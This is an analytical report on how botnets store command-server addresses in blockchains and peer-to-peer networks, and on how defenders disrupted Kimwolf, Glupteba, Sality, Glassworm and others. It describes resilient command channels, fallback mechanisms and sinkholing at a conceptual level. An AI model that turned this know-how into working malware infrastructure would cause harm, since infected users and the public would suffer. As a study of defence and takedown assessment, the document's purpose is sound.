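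Defenders have attacked a gateway directly at least once, in spring 2021. The target was BDNS, a service that looked up blockchain names for browser extensions. BDNS lost seven ordinary domain names and a server, and Spamhaus blocklisted several of its addresses. Its extensions kept working for a time through addresses the defenders had missed, and it moved some equipment to a Swedish host that promised to resist pressure. By August 2022 none of its listed addresses worked. Randall and colleagues conclude that defenders should find all of a gateway's addresses and shut them down together.

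Malware can avoid gateways by including a small program that reads the blockchain directly. Defenders would then have to block the computers through which new participants join the blockchain, which on a popular one would also shut out legitimate users.

### How few people used .bit

A network owner who blocks .bit and Emercoin's domain endings harms few other people. Randall and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Kalodner and colleagues, who found that only 28 of 120,000 registered .bit names led to meaningful websites. Speculators held most of the rest.

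In *Unravelling Ariadne's Thread* (2019), Patsakis and colleagues examined the records of Namecoin and Emercoin and warned of phishing and malware. They found many names copied from the 1,000 most visited websites, most of which sent visitors to pornography. In 2021 Casino, Lykousas and colleagues checked every network address in the two systems and found that at least one security service had flagged more than half as malicious. Only 28% of Namecoin's addresses and 8% of Emercoin's had no link to a flagged address. A shared email address was enough to count as a link, so these figures probably overstate the number of criminal servers. Even so, they suggest that blocking the two systems would disrupt little legitimate use.

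### Kimwolf moves to the Ethereum Name Service

The Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which started in 2017, stores names ending in .eth on the Ethereum blockchain. People mostly use these names in place of the long codes that identify cryptocurrency accounts, but an owner can also attach text to a name. Randall and colleagues collected 667,369 ENS names and found no sign that malware used them. They thought that fees, which ranged from $60 to $140 per change during their tests, kept malware operators away.

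Kimwolf's operators adopted ENS in December 2025. Their botnet consists mainly of Android TV boxes, which relay other people's traffic and flood websites with requests. XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed*, by the research team of a Chinese security company, records what led to the change:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 December | XLab takes over one of the command domains |
| 4 December | An unknown party disables another, and about 1.83 million network addresses contact XLab's server that day |
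| 6 December | A new version of the malware appears with six new domains |
| 10 December | Someone disables a new domain |
| 12 December | Kimwolf starts using an ENS name |

XLab mentions at least three takedowns by unknown parties, whereas Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counts two in December. Both attribute the move to these losses. XLab estimated that Kimwolf had infected more than 1.8 million devices. Home IP addresses change, which inflates such a count, but XLab controlled only some of the domains and so saw only some of the bots. The number of bots reaching XLab's server later fell to about 200,000 a day because the operators had sent the others elsewhere, so the drop doesn't mean that the devices were clean.

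Even a $140 fee matters little to Kimwolf's operator, who is trying to keep control of more than a million machines. A DGA on ENS would be prohibitively expensive, but Kimwolf needs only one name, and the operator pays only when changing the server address in the name's text record.

CyberScoop writes that ENS puts Kimwolf's command address beyond registrars' control, but bots need a gateway to read the record. XLab's claim that the channel "cannot be blocked" is therefore true only of the record itself. A version of Kimwolf that Unit 42 found in February 2026 used five public Ethereum gateways, so defenders would need all five to refuse the lookup. Some copies also used a sixth, on a rented server that Unit 42 believes the operators probably control, which the hosting company could switch off. If ENS failed, the bots fell back on an address in Tor, a network that hides a server's location.

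The record also points to an ordinary server, and defenders with a copy of the malware can read each new address as soon as the bots can. Unit 42 linked 22 of Kimwolf's servers to a single hosting network in Saint Petersburg, where the operators had set them up between mid-December and the end of January. The hosting company could have disconnected them, but the operators would only have needed to change the record.

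### What the March 2026 action cut

On 19 March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets, which the US Department of Justice named as Kimwolf, Aisuru, JackSkid and Mossad. XLab attributes Kimwolf and Aisuru to the same group. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that US investigators used warrants to seize US-registered domains, virtual servers and other equipment. The Canadian and German actions targeted people who ran the botnets. SecurityWeek's *Aisuru and Kimwolf DDoS Botnets Disrupted in International Operation* adds that several large technology companies took part.

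The four botnets had infected more than three million devices in total, but that figure doesn't show how many the operation freed. Seizing a server cuts off the bots that use it, but a warrant served on a registrar or hosting company can't change an ENS record. Police would have needed the private key to change it, perhaps obtained from one of the people targeted in Canada or Germany. Unit 42's analysis, updated in August to include the seizure, mentions no change to the record. Anyone who still had the key could have directed the remaining bots to a new server.

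### The cost of blocking a popular blockchain

Randall and colleagues predicted that a blockchain naming system would become a serious threat once it was cheap, easy to use and popular, because blocking it would then harm too many people. Blockchain names have not become popular. Mainstream browsers never supported them, and in June 2026 the registrar Namecheap stopped supporting Handshake, another such system, according to webhosting.today's *Namecheap ends Handshake TLD support as web3 domain projects retreat* (2026). OXIL (2025), a British research company, also describes blockchain names as a small part of the naming system.

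Kimwolf didn't need ENS to be popular, because the gateways it uses serve everyone who reads Ethereum. The harm to other people depends on what a defender blocks:

| What a defender blocks | Who else loses |
|---|---|
| All .bit names | The owners and visitors of a few genuine sites |
| Kimwolf's ENS name, at the gateways | Nobody, but every gateway has to cooperate |
| All ENS names | People who use them to send payments |
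| The public Ethereum gateways | Everyone whose wallet or other software reads Ethereum through them |

Unit 42 therefore advises organisations to watch for devices that contact these gateways without good reason, rather than block the gateways. A company can do this easily, since a TV box has no need to read a blockchain, and can then disconnect only that device. But most of Kimwolf's bots are in homes, where nobody monitors the traffic. An internet provider usually sees one address for a whole household, so it can't easily tell an infected TV box from a laptop with a cryptocurrency wallet.

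## Cutting off orders stored in blockchain transactions and smart contracts

Kimwolf's bots read their server's address from a text record attached to a blockchain name, but an operator can also store an address on a blockchain without using a name. Many blockchains let people attach a short message to a payment, and that message can contain the address. Some also store programs, called smart contracts, which can hold the address as data.

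### Messages in payments and data in contracts

A Bitcoin transaction has room for up to 80 bytes of free text, enough for a domain name. Google's *Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief* (2021) compares this field to the memo line on a cheque. The malware contains the number of the operator's Bitcoin account. It downloads the account's latest transaction, decrypts the message and connects to the server named there. If the operator loses that server, he sends another transaction. The security company Nozomi Networks mentions an earlier variant in the Cerber ransomware that needed no message. Cerber formed a domain name by adding .top to the first six characters of the account that received a payment.

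Nobody can change a smart contract's code once it is on the blockchain, but operators often change the data it stores. Magee, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) explain in *New Group on the Block* that the permanent code can include a function that overwrites this data. The operator calls that function from his own account. The malware contains the contract's address, which stays the same, and retrieves whatever the contract holds at the time. Some operators also store malicious code in contracts, and the victim's machine downloads and runs that code.

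The operator signs a transaction and pays a fee to update the data, because every computer that runs the blockchain has to record the change. Reading the data is free because a single computer answers the request from its own copy. The blockchain doesn't record these requests, so defenders can't use it to count infected machines. Only the company that answered the requests might have a log.

Updates are public and permanent, as they are for blockchain names. Anyone who can decrypt an operator's messages can read every address the operator has posted, with its date.

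### Glupteba and Google's lawsuit

The Glupteba botnet stole passwords, mined cryptocurrency and rented out its victims' internet connections. Google estimated in 2021 that it had infected more than a million machines. The bots normally reached their command servers through domain names fixed in their code. If those servers stopped responding, the bots checked three Bitcoin accounts for the domain name of a replacement. Google told a court that nobody could eradicate the botnet entirely without neutralising this fallback.

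Google first targeted the parts of the Glupteba operation outside the blockchain. According to Google's *Disrupting the Glupteba operation*, it removed about 63 million Google Docs that had distributed the malware, along with 1,183 Google accounts and 908 cloud projects. In early December 2021, it worked with Cloudflare and several hosting companies to shut down servers and put warning pages in front of the malicious domains.

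On 2 December, Google also sued two men in Russia and 15 unknown people. Google's *New action to combat cyber crime* calls this the first lawsuit against a botnet that used a blockchain. The restraining order that followed let Google ask companies that served the botnet's domains and network addresses to make reasonable best efforts to disrupt the botnet, according to *Opinion and Order* (Cote, 2022), the ruling that largely decided the case. The botnet's messages stayed on the Bitcoin blockchain, and Google warned that the operators would probably use them to regain control.

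They had already begun. These dates come from Cote's ruling and from a timeline that Nozomi Networks later compiled:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2021 | Google files its suit |
| 6 December | The operators register three new domains |
| 7 December | The court issues the restraining order, and the operators post the first new domain on Bitcoin |
| 8 and 9 December | They post the other two |
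| 12 and 13 December | They post two addresses in the Tor network |
| 25 and 29 December | They post two more domains, then nothing for five months |
| June 2022 | Posts resume from new Bitcoin accounts |

For a few weeks, the operators could redirect bots that had lost their server. Nozomi Networks believes that Google's action abruptly ended this campaign, even though the Bitcoin record was intact and the operators could have kept adding to it.

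The botnet that appeared in June 2022 used 17 Bitcoin accounts, none of which Nozomi Networks had seen before. A bot that checked only the three old accounts could not have found the new servers. Nozomi Networks thinks the operators built the campaign from scratch, which would mean infecting new machines, though they may have given some bots the new account numbers before losing contact. New infections could be cheap. Unit 42 reproduces a price list from a criminal service that charged $70 for 1,000 infections outside Europe and the United States. At that rate, infecting a million machines would cost $70,000, though Glupteba's operators may have paid a different price.

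Accounts of the damage to Glupteba differ. In November 2022, Google's *A ruling in our legal case against the Glupteba botnet* reported 78% fewer infected machines than a year earlier, by the company's own count, but acknowledged that the operators had resumed some activity. Nozomi Networks concluded a few weeks later that the lawsuit had probably not hurt the operators badly, because the new campaign was much larger. It based this on the operators' equipment, citing more Bitcoin accounts and a tenfold rise in Tor servers, although its own timeline lists two Tor addresses in 2021 and nine in 2022. The operators could have had more servers and still had fewer victims. Unit 42 found Glupteba in a widespread campaign in 2023, with victims in at least 11 countries, but gave no total.

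### What the Bitcoin record gave away

Nozomi Networks searched the entire Bitcoin blockchain and tried every known Glupteba key on every message. It also extracted account numbers from more than 1,500 samples of the malware. All the newer samples it found contained the same key, so one sample was enough to read every message of that generation. The company's tables list 24 accounts in four campaigns going back to June 2019.

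The researchers compared the messages with domain registration records and found that the operators often bought a name only a day or two before posting it. On 27 October 2022, the operators registered 17 names, each under a different ending, and posted most of them two days later. These were ordinary domain names, which a registrar or registry could suspend. Defenders could also have looked for new domains in public certificate logs, because the operators' security certificates followed a recognisable pattern.

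The researchers also traced the coins that paid for the messages back to at least five merchants and exchanges. An exchange that checks its customers' identities could tell police who bought the coins.

### An offer to sell the keys

The two defendants missed their deadline and then appeared through a New York lawyer, saying they had heard about the case from friends in late January. Google replied that they must have known earlier, because they had set up new servers after Google took the old ones offline. The court gave them a chance to defend themselves. According to Cote, they turned over no devices and said they could testify only in Russia, Belarus or Kazakhstan.

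In September 2022 the two defendants offered Google the private keys to the Glupteba botnet's Bitcoin accounts in exchange for $1 million each, $110,000 for their lawyer and a promise that Google would not report them to the police. They said their former employer had the keys and would provide them if the case settled. Google called the offer extortionate and reported it to law enforcement. Judge Cote entered a default judgment against both men and imposed financial penalties on them and their lawyer. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York later refused to reconsider the penalties, saying in *Google LLC v. Dmitry Starovikov, et al* (2022) that the men had used their ability to shut down the botnet to extort money.

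If Google had bought the keys for $2 million, it could have posted the address of a sinkhole, and bots that checked those accounts would have gone there. But Google would have had to trust the sellers, whom it was suing for fraud, not to keep copies. If the operators had posted again, the bots would have followed the newer message.

### EtherHiding

In September 2023 a criminal group that Google calls UNC5142 began using smart contracts to infect visitors to hacked WordPress sites, a technique known as EtherHiding. The group added a short script to each site. In a visitor's browser, the script fetched more code from a contract on BNB Smart Chain, a blockchain similar to Ethereum, and displayed a fake notice that Chrome needed an update. Visitors who clicked the notice installed malware. The group used the contract to control the infection of new victims, as Torpig did with Twitter trends,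 and the installed malware had its own command servers.

By June 2025 Google had found about 14,000 web pages with the group's script. Magee and colleagues report that the group had moved from one contract to three so it could change the fake notice or the download address without touching the hacked sites. Each change cost between $0.25 and $1.50. The script still had to contain the first contract's address, so a gateway could have disabled every page that relied on it by blocking requests for that contract. Google has seen no activity from the group since late July 2025 and doesn't know whether it stopped or changed its methods.

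*DPRK Adopts EtherHiding* (Kojusner, Wallace and Dobson, 2025) describes the first state-backed group that Google saw using the technique. Since February 2025, North Korean operators posing as recruiters had been giving software developers a coding test that contained malware. The malware read its next stage from a contract on BNB Smart Chain, which the operators updated more than 20 times in four months at an average cost of $1.37 per update. Later stages came from messages in Ethereum transactions. The last stage, which gave the operators remote control of the machine, connected to an ordinary server.

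Both groups' malware read the blockchain through gateways run by other companies. UNC5142's script sent its requests to a blockchain node hosted by another company. The North Korean malware used companies that copy blockchain data into their own searchable databases. Both kinds of company can see who is sending requests and refuse to answer them.

Google contacted the gateways that the North Korean group used. Kojusner and colleagues say that some acted quickly and several others did not respond. They don't name or count the companies, or say whether any infected machine stopped receiving instructions. The malware queried several gateways at once for its later stages, so one working gateway could have been enough to deliver them.

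### Overlord and other cases from 2026

In November 2026 Cisco's security researchers described Overlord, a program that lets an operator control a victim's computer. Raghuprasad (2026), in *UAT-12643*, reports that its operators put encrypted server addresses in messages attached to transactions on Solana, another blockchain. This let them move to a new server without reinstalling the malware, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Raghuprasad suspects a North Korean group, with low confidence, partly because such groups had used both Overlord and Solana messages before. Other criminals had also used them, so the link is weak. He gives no count of victims.

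The operators had left their server's main folder open to the internet. Its contents showed that the same server delivered the malicious files and ran the control services for both Overlord and a separate password stealer. A hosting company could have stopped all of this by disconnecting that server. The operators could then have posted a new address for Overlord on Solana, but Raghuprasad describes no such lookup in the password stealer. The stolen files went to a file-sharing site, and the operators received the download link in a Discord message, so the file-sharing company and Discord could also have interfered.

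In another 2026 case, a Russian-speaking group kept a fallback channel in a smart contract on the Polygon blockchain, according to ITPro's *Cisco sounds alarm over new Russian malware campaign*. Operators have also used the TRON blockchain, Raghuprasad writes in a companion article to the Overlord report.

### Can defenders take such a channel down?

Raghuprasad's companion article calls these dead drops "bulletproof", and Nozomi Networks writes that defenders have no way to erase a Bitcoin transaction. As with Kimwolf's name, only the record is out of defenders' reach. A bot also needs a gateway, a working server and an operator who can post the next address, and defenders can act against all three.

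Asking gateways to refuse the malware's requests does the least harm to others, but as with Kimwolf, every gateway on the malware's list has to cooperate. Glupteba usually read the Bitcoin blockchain through two websites, blockchain.com and blockstream.info. If both had refused requests for the botnet's accounts, most of the fallback would probably have failed. Cote's summary of the restraining order, however, mentions only companies that served the botnet's own domains and addresses. Google's experience in 2025 suggests that some gateways won't reply when asked. Public warnings don't block access. BscScan, a website for browsing BNB Smart Chain, marked a contract as malicious, but malware could still read it.

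Shutting down the server works until the operator posts another address. Each replacement costs the operator a transaction fee of about a dollar, plus the rent for a new server and often the price of a domain. A defender who shuts down each new server quickly can therefore make the channel expensive and unreliable. Glupteba's operators replaced their servers for three weeks in December 2021 and then gave up on those accounts.

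Defenders can move faster by having a program check the operator's account every few minutes and send each new address to hosting companies and resolver operators. This helps less when the address is a Tor address, as many of Glupteba's were in 2022, because Tor hides which company hosts the server, though a network owner can still block Tor.

Organisations can also block blockchain traffic altogether. Nozomi Networks recommends this, and Google says companies can block the addresses of blockchain computers through Chrome's settings. The Chrome setting would stop a script on a hacked website but not a separate program such as Overlord. Raghuprasad recommends monitoring for unusual blockchain requests. A hospital or a factory could block all such requests with little disruption. But the North Korean group went after cryptocurrency developers, and Overlord's operators seem to have targeted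 people who own cryptocurrency. These people need the gateways, so blocking is least practical for the operators' preferred targets.

Arresting the person who holds the private key would do more. If nobody else has a copy, nobody can use the blockchain record to announce a new server after the hosting company disconnects the last one posted. But the key holder is hard to reach. Glupteba's defendants were in Russia, and their lawyer said they opposed testifying in any country that might extradite them.

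Defenders can sometimes cut off orders without the operator's key. Elastic Security Labs' *PHANTOMPULSE* analyses malware that reads the latest transaction involving the operator's account without checking who sent it. Anyone can send a transaction to a public account, so a defender could redirect every infected machine to a sinkhole with one cheap payment. The operator could post again, and both sides would then have to keep sending newer transactions. A rival criminal could take over the machines in the same way. A defender would be wise to get a court order first, since the payment would redirect computers in many countries.

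### If the operator runs his own node

An operator could avoid outside gateways by running a node, a computer that keeps its own copy of the blockchain. Google had not seen either group do this. Kojusner and colleagues say that a full node takes a lot of computing resources, is slow to set up and leaves traces that investigators can follow.

The node's location also matters. If the operator runs one node for all the bots, the malware has to contain that node's address, and a hosting company can disconnect the node like any other server. If every bot runs a full node, each victim's machine has to download and store a copy of the blockchain, and the machine's owner may well notice. Google's objection applies less to a small program that reads the blockchain without keeping a full copy, although its traffic could still stand out in an office where nobody uses cryptocurrency.

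## Disrupting peer-to-peer networks and malware with several channels

Malware that reads a blockchain usually still connects to a server, which a hosting company can switch off. In a peer-to-peer botnet, the infected machines pass orders among themselves, so the operator doesn't need a central server and defenders have no single company to ask for help. Defenders have to join the network and change the information each machine stores about the others.

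### How orders spread through lists of neighbours

Each bot keeps a list of addresses for some other bots, its neighbours. The operator signs an order and gives it to a few bots. Other bots regularly request anything new from their neighbours, check the signature on what they receive, and pass it on when another bot requests it. After enough rounds, the order reaches most of the botnet.

Owners switch infected machines on and off, so a bot also tests the entries on its list, drops those that stop answering and gets replacements from its neighbours. Most bots are behind a home router or company firewall and can't receive incoming connections, so they depend on the minority that can.

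In *SoK*, a 2013 comparison of active peer-to-peer botnets, Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues identify two weaknesses in this design. The machines have to cooperate with one another, and they can't verify each other's identities without the kind of central authority the design avoids. A defender can therefore pose as a bot.

The researchers describe the botnet as a directed graph, in which each machine is a point and an arrow runs from machine A to machine B if B is on A's list. Defenders have sinkholed the botnet when every active machine lists at least one sinkhole and can reach no other machine on its list. Suppose A lists B, C and D. If defenders replace only B and C with sinkholes, A can still get an order from D and pass it to any machine that asks.

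Emptying the lists without adding sinkholes works less well. When Rossow and colleagues isolated a single reachable machine, it soon recovered, because other bots still had its address and contacted it. A machine behind a firewall can stay cut off permanently, but the defenders lose contact with it too and can't warn its owner.

Posing as a bot also gives a much more complete count. On one day in November 2012, the researchers ran a program that went from list to list in the larger of two networks in the Sality botnet, and 8,244 addresses responded. That same day, 912,090 addresses, about 110 times as many, contacted a machine that the researchers had planted on the bots' lists three weeks earlier. Some bots changed address during the day, so there were fewer machines than addresses. In another botnet, whose bots had unique identifiers, 193,495 addresses belonged to about 140,000 machines.

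### Which networks were hardest to sinkhole

Rossow and colleagues divide a sinkhole operation into three steps. Defenders spread the sinkholes' addresses, remove the real neighbours from the bots' lists, and then make sure the isolated bots can't recover through another channel. The researchers tested prototypes of these attacks on live botnets and found large differences.

| Botnet | Changing the lists | Fallback | Assessment in 2013 |
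|---|---|---|---|
| Kelihos | Defenders can replace a whole list at once | Domain names with rotating addresses | Relatively easy, but the operators often change the protocol |
| ZeroAccess | Newer entries push out older ones | None | Feasible, if defenders keep sending new entries |
| Sality | Entries with a good record resist replacement | None | "Extremely resilient" |
| Peer-to-peer Zeus | Defenders can change up to ten entries per message | Fixed addresses, then generated domain names | Only temporary success while the fallbacks work |

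A botnet's technical strength did not determine how long it lasted. ZeroAccess was among the longest-lived peer-to-peer botnets in 2012, although defenders could have sinkholed it fairly easily. Researchers sinkholed the first version of Kelihos in September 2011 and the second in March 2012, but by November a third was running on essentially the same protocol. Sinkholing had isolated the infected machines but left the operators free to infect more.

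### GameOver Zeus and its generated names

Peer-to-peer Zeus, better known as GameOver Zeus, stole bank passwords. It appeared in September 2011, after defenders had routinely attacked earlier versions that relied on central servers.

Its bots accepted new neighbours readily, though they ignored any address that contacted them too often. Their fallback was a bigger problem for defenders. A bot that had received no update for seven days tried a set of addresses hardcoded in it. If that failed, it used a domain-generation algorithm (DGA) that produced 1,000 names a week, and tried names at random to download a new list of neighbours. Defenders could not use fake updates to stop bots from triggering the fallback, because the operator signed the real ones.

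Isolating the bots therefore gave defenders about a week before the bots turned to their fallbacks. After that, defenders had to control some 52,000 domain names a year for as long as infected machines remained. Rossow and colleagues concluded that an operation would need several domain registries to work together, along with an attack on the lists.

In the 2014 operation, defenders manipulated the bots' peer lists, according to *Peer Pressure* (2026) by the American security company CrowdStrike. Plohmann's registration data show that they also took domain names generated by the DGA.

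### Sality

Sality had no fallback channel, but its lists were harder to change. It began in 2003 as a virus that attaches itself to program files, and a peer-to-peer version followed in early 2008. Its only function was to install other malware. For the last eight years it mainly installed EggJagger. When a victim copies a cryptocurrency address, EggJagger replaces it with one of the operator's, so that the payment goes to him. CrowdStrike estimates that he stole at least $150,000 this way. He also used the bots to flood websites with traffic, including a Ukrainian forum where people were discussing the Russian attack on Kharkiv in February 2022.

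On 31 August 2026, CrowdStrike began isolating the bots in partnership with the FBI, other American agencies and the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks infected machines. CrowdStrike estimated that the botnet had over 15,000 machines. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) gives a total of more than 11 million over Sality's whole history. Rossow and colleagues had seen about a million addresses in one day in 2012, so the botnet had probably lost most of its machines before the operation began.

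CrowdStrike could join Sality's network because its bots did not verify new members. The bots accepted any publicly reachable machine that gave the right replies as a neighbour, and they couldn't distinguish a sinkhole from an infected computer.

Every 40 minutes, each Sality bot checked whether the machines on its list still answered. Those that did gained reputation, while those that failed lost it and eventually dropped off the list. In 2012 this system had been Sality's main protection, because a new machine could only replace an entry with a low reputation. Rossow and colleagues found a flaw that let them invalidate well-established entries in the lists of bots they could reach, but they found no way to do this to bots behind firewalls. Their sinkholes could also earn a high reputation by answering correctly, and bots then recommended them to other bots.

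CrowdStrike used the same checks to dismantle the network. It began with the reachable machines that formed the backbone, invalidating the real entries on their lists and inserting sinkholes. It couldn't contact machines behind firewalls, so it waited for them to check in with a sinkhole and then emptied their lists. A machine that is always on makes 36 rounds of checks a day, so the wait can be short once a sinkhole is on its list. CrowdStrike does not explain how it overcame the obstacle that had stopped Rossow and colleagues.

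The operator could not repair these weaknesses. A botnet with a central server can send its bots new code, but Sality infected other programs' files. According to CrowdStrike, an updated version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files and would have split the botnet. Version 4 had already caused a similar split. It fixed a serious flaw in how the bots downloaded files, but it formed a separate network from version 3. In November 2012, the researchers' planted machines received messages from 95,809 addresses in the version 4 network, about a tenth as many as in the version 3 network. Both networks were still running in 2026, so defenders could study the protocol for years with little risk that it would change.

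After the lists were emptied, some bots still had web addresses from earlier orders and could have downloaded new malware from them. Help Net Security's *Global sinkhole operation ends Sality botnet’s 23-year run* reports that investigators in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania seized the domains that hosted those files. Rossow and colleagues had warned that malware installed by Sality might have its own command channel, which the operator could use to recover the machines. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it found any such malware.

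Programs that Sality had already installed also keep running, so EggJagger can presumably keep diverting payments until someone removes it. Sality can still copy itself to other machines without orders, which is a reason to keep the sinkholes running. Shadowserver is working with internet providers to find and warn the owners of infected machines.

Kapko reported on 2 September that CrowdStrike considered the botnet irrecoverable. That was two days after the operation, too early to know how the operator, whom officials had not named, would respond. Even if the botnet stayed inactive for the first few months, it could still return. The Hacker News' *Retadup Worm Resurfaces 7 Years After Takedown to Spread CoffeeLoader Malware* (2026) describes how another worm's servers came back into use long after defenders had shut it down.

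### Glassworm's four channels

Glassworm's operators gave their malware several ways to find a command server. They targeted software developers by hiding it in code editor extensions and packages of ready-made code. According to The Hacker News' *Open VSX Supply Chain Attack Used Compromised Dev Account to Spread GlassWorm* (2026), the malware stole browser logins, cryptocurrency wallets and the credentials developers use to publish their work. The operators used stolen credentials to insert malware into more than 300 GitHub projects.

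CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) describes four channels. One used BitTorrent, a file-sharing network whose users' computers jointly store a large index called a distributed hash table. No company owns this table, and anyone can add a record to it.

| Channel | What the malware got from it | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| Messages on the Solana blockchain | Server addresses | Gateway companies could refuse requests, but nobody could delete the messages |
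| BitTorrent's distributed table | Settings, stored under public keys fixed in the malware | No single owner |
| Google Calendar event titles | Locations of files on the servers | Google |
| Rented servers | Further malware | The hosting companies |

CrowdStrike, with help from Google and Shadowserver, cut all four of Glassworm's channels simultaneously at 14:00 UTC on 26 May 2026, because the operators could have used any remaining channel to reach their bots again. Shadowserver's chief executive told CyberScoop that CrowdStrike did most of the work (*CrowdStrike disrupts Glassworm botnet that preyed on open-source supply chain*).

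Cutting everything at once is demanding, because one failure can undo the rest. Suppose that defenders have a 95% chance of cutting each channel and that the chances are independent:

0.95⁴ = 81%

They would then leave the operators a way back in roughly one attempt out of five.

CrowdStrike presents the operation as proof that defenders can act without "years of judicial process". But that process could have let a judge outside the company examine the plan. Rossow and colleagues had already noted in 2013 that sinkholing means sending unsolicited messages to strangers' computers, which some people consider unethical, and they called for clear limits on what authorities may do to peer-to-peer botnets. Police and prosecutors did take part in the Sality case.

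### How CrowdStrike neutralised Solana and BitTorrent

CrowdStrike's account does not explain how it neutralised the two channels that no single company controls.

It does show that every infected machine now contacts a server run by CrowdStrike, so something the malware reads or connects to must lead there. Defenders may have taken over servers or addresses named in the existing records, or found a way to make the malware accept a record of their own. Either would work without deleting anything from Solana.

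The bots of Storm, the worm that used fast flux, also looked up their command server in a distributed table. Rossow and colleagues describe earlier research showing that defenders could predict where in the table the bots would look and put their own machines there to keep the bots from finding the server. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it did anything similar on BitTorrent.

The method determines what the operators can still do. If CrowdStrike only took over the old servers, whoever holds the private keys could still post a new address, as with Kimwolf's name. CrowdStrike did redirect the machines that relied on the Solana channel, although Truesec's *GlassWorm*, written about the first wave of infected extensions, had said that the channel "cannot be taken down".

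### The extensions found in October 2026

On 2 October, four months after the operation, Boychenko (2026) reported two malicious colour themes for code editors in *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders*. They belonged to a cluster linked to Glassworm, with thousands of installs across two marketplaces. It isn't yet clear whether the operators had recovered, the themes were left over from before May, or someone had copied the methods.

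A leftover extension is plausible because the operators often published a harmless extension and made it malicious in a later update. In April, The Hacker News (2026) reported 73 copies of legitimate extensions. Researchers had confirmed six as malicious and considered the rest dormant. SC Media found that all 73 soon disappeared from Open VSX, one of the marketplaces, but the operators may have had other unnoticed extensions.

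Someone could also have copied the methods, which researchers had described publicly. The use of Solana doesn't identify the operators, since Overlord's operators also post server addresses there.

Only the command channel could provide evidence of a recovery. If the themes read new messages from Glassworm's old Solana accounts, whoever posted those messages has the original private keys. If the themes only try to contact servers that have been offline since May, they are more likely leftovers. Even a real recovery might involve only newly infected machines, while the old ones still contact CrowdStrike.

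Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work against attackers, told CyberScoop that the aim was to make the operators spend time and money on rebuilding, and that such an operation "may not eliminate the threat actor entirely".

### How long to wait before acting

Defenders should map every fallback channel before they disrupt any channel, as GameOver Zeus and Glassworm show. A partial takedown warns the operator, who can use a surviving channel to move the bots and change the malware. Defenders may then have to start their analysis again.

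The map can also go out of date while they prepare. Kimwolf, for example, had moved to an Ethereum name before the seizures of March 2026. *Boîtiers Android TV* (2026), from the French technology site Clubic, concludes that the authorities had hit a system the operators were already abandoning, although it is not clear whether the same people run the new version.

Meanwhile, the malware continues to harm people. CrowdStrike's published rules for detecting Glassworm are dated 13 and 23 March 2026. The later rule appears to detect the BitTorrent component, which suggests the company knew about this channel nine weeks before it acted. The malware was spreading fast at the time. The Hacker News' *GlassWorm Supply-Chain Attack Abuses 72 Open VSX Extensions to Target Developers* (2026) gives an estimate of 151 GitHub projects affected between 3 and 9 March alone, and the 73 copied extensions followed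 in early April. CrowdStrike doesn't say when it had identified all four channels, so it may not have been able to act much sooner.

Europol traces the police work on Sality back to 2017. EggJagger became the main payload about a year later, so nearly all of EggJagger's estimated $150,000 in thefts took place while police were working on the case. The thefts average about $19,000 a year over eight years, which is a modest sum for an international operation to prevent, but this figure excludes everything else that Sality installed.

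Waiting was easier to justify for Sality than for Glassworm. Sality's protocol could not change, so the defenders' knowledge stayed valid. Glassworm's operators kept adding programming languages and marketplaces, and each stolen credential could help them reach more victims. A long delay would have increased the harm and might have left defenders with more channels to cut.

Whether defenders should attempt a partial takedown early depends on how much it would delay a complete one. Suppose it would stop a botnet for ten days, but the operator's changes in response would delay a complete takedown by 30. If the malware does about the same harm each day, waiting is better for victims. If nobody expects to manage a complete takedown, the ten-day interruption is worthwhile.

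Defenders can also reduce the harm in the meantime without touching the command channel, by removing infected extensions from marketplaces and cancelling stolen credentials. Open VSX removed Glassworm's extensions as researchers reported them, though not always immediately. One researcher found that three of the four extensions infected on 30 January were still available on 2 February.

A fallback that starts after a delay also gives defenders time. GameOver Zeus's bots waited seven days before trying other routes, so defenders could begin isolating them before controlling every generated domain name, as long as they had the rest ready within the week. CrowdStrike's analysis of Glassworm describes no comparable delay, so acting on all four channels at once was safer.

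## Judging whether a takedown worked

In May 2025 Microsoft and several police agencies acted against Lumma, a password stealer that its developer rented to other criminals. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* (2025) says the partners seized or blocked about 2,300 domains and "severed communications" between the malware and its victims. It also says Lumma had infected more than 394,000 Windows computers in the previous two months.

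The figure of 394,000 counts computers infected before the operation, and some owners may already have removed the malware. It therefore does not show how many computers the operation made safe. Microsoft gave no figure for computers cut off or cleaned, or for thefts prevented.

### Four measures

These are separate results, and each needs its own data.

| Measure | Data needed | How long to wait |
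|---|---|---|
| Domains or servers removed | Lookups and connection tests from several networks | Days |
| Machines cut off | A count of active bots before the action and a sinkhole count after it | Weeks, and longer than the slowest fallback takes to start |
| Machines cleaned | Repeated counts from a sinkhole that stays in service | Years |
| Harm reduced | Thefts, spam or attacks before and after, including those that use rival malware | Months at least |

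The first measure is the easiest to announce because defenders know what they seized, but it is a poor guide to the others if the malware has another channel. The second and third are easy to confuse because a sinkhole's count falls both when owners clean their machines and when the operator regains control of them, as happened with Kimwolf.

### Counting machines: the Torpig takeover

Stone-Gross and colleagues controlled the Torpig botnet's command domains for ten days in 2009. In that time, 1,247,642 network addresses contacted their server. Each bot sent an identifier computed from its hard disk's model and serial number, so the researchers could also count machines.

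The identifiers were not quite unique. In 2,079 cases, reports with the same identifier disagreed about details such as the version of Windows. The researchers therefore combined the identifier with those details, which gave 182,914 machines. They then subtracted 114 that appeared to belong to other researchers or curious outsiders, leaving 182,800:

1,247,642 / 182,800 = 6.8 addresses per machine

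Most of the gap between the number of addresses and the number of infected machines arose because internet providers change the addresses they assign to customers. One infected machine had 694 addresses in ten days. The average number of addresses per machine ranged from 1.75 in the Netherlands to 13.35 in Germany. Ranking countries by addresses would have put Italy and Germany ahead of the United States, which had the most infected machines.

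Counting internet addresses can also underestimate the number of bots, because computers in an office or home often share one address. The researchers found 9,336 bots behind 2,753 addresses.

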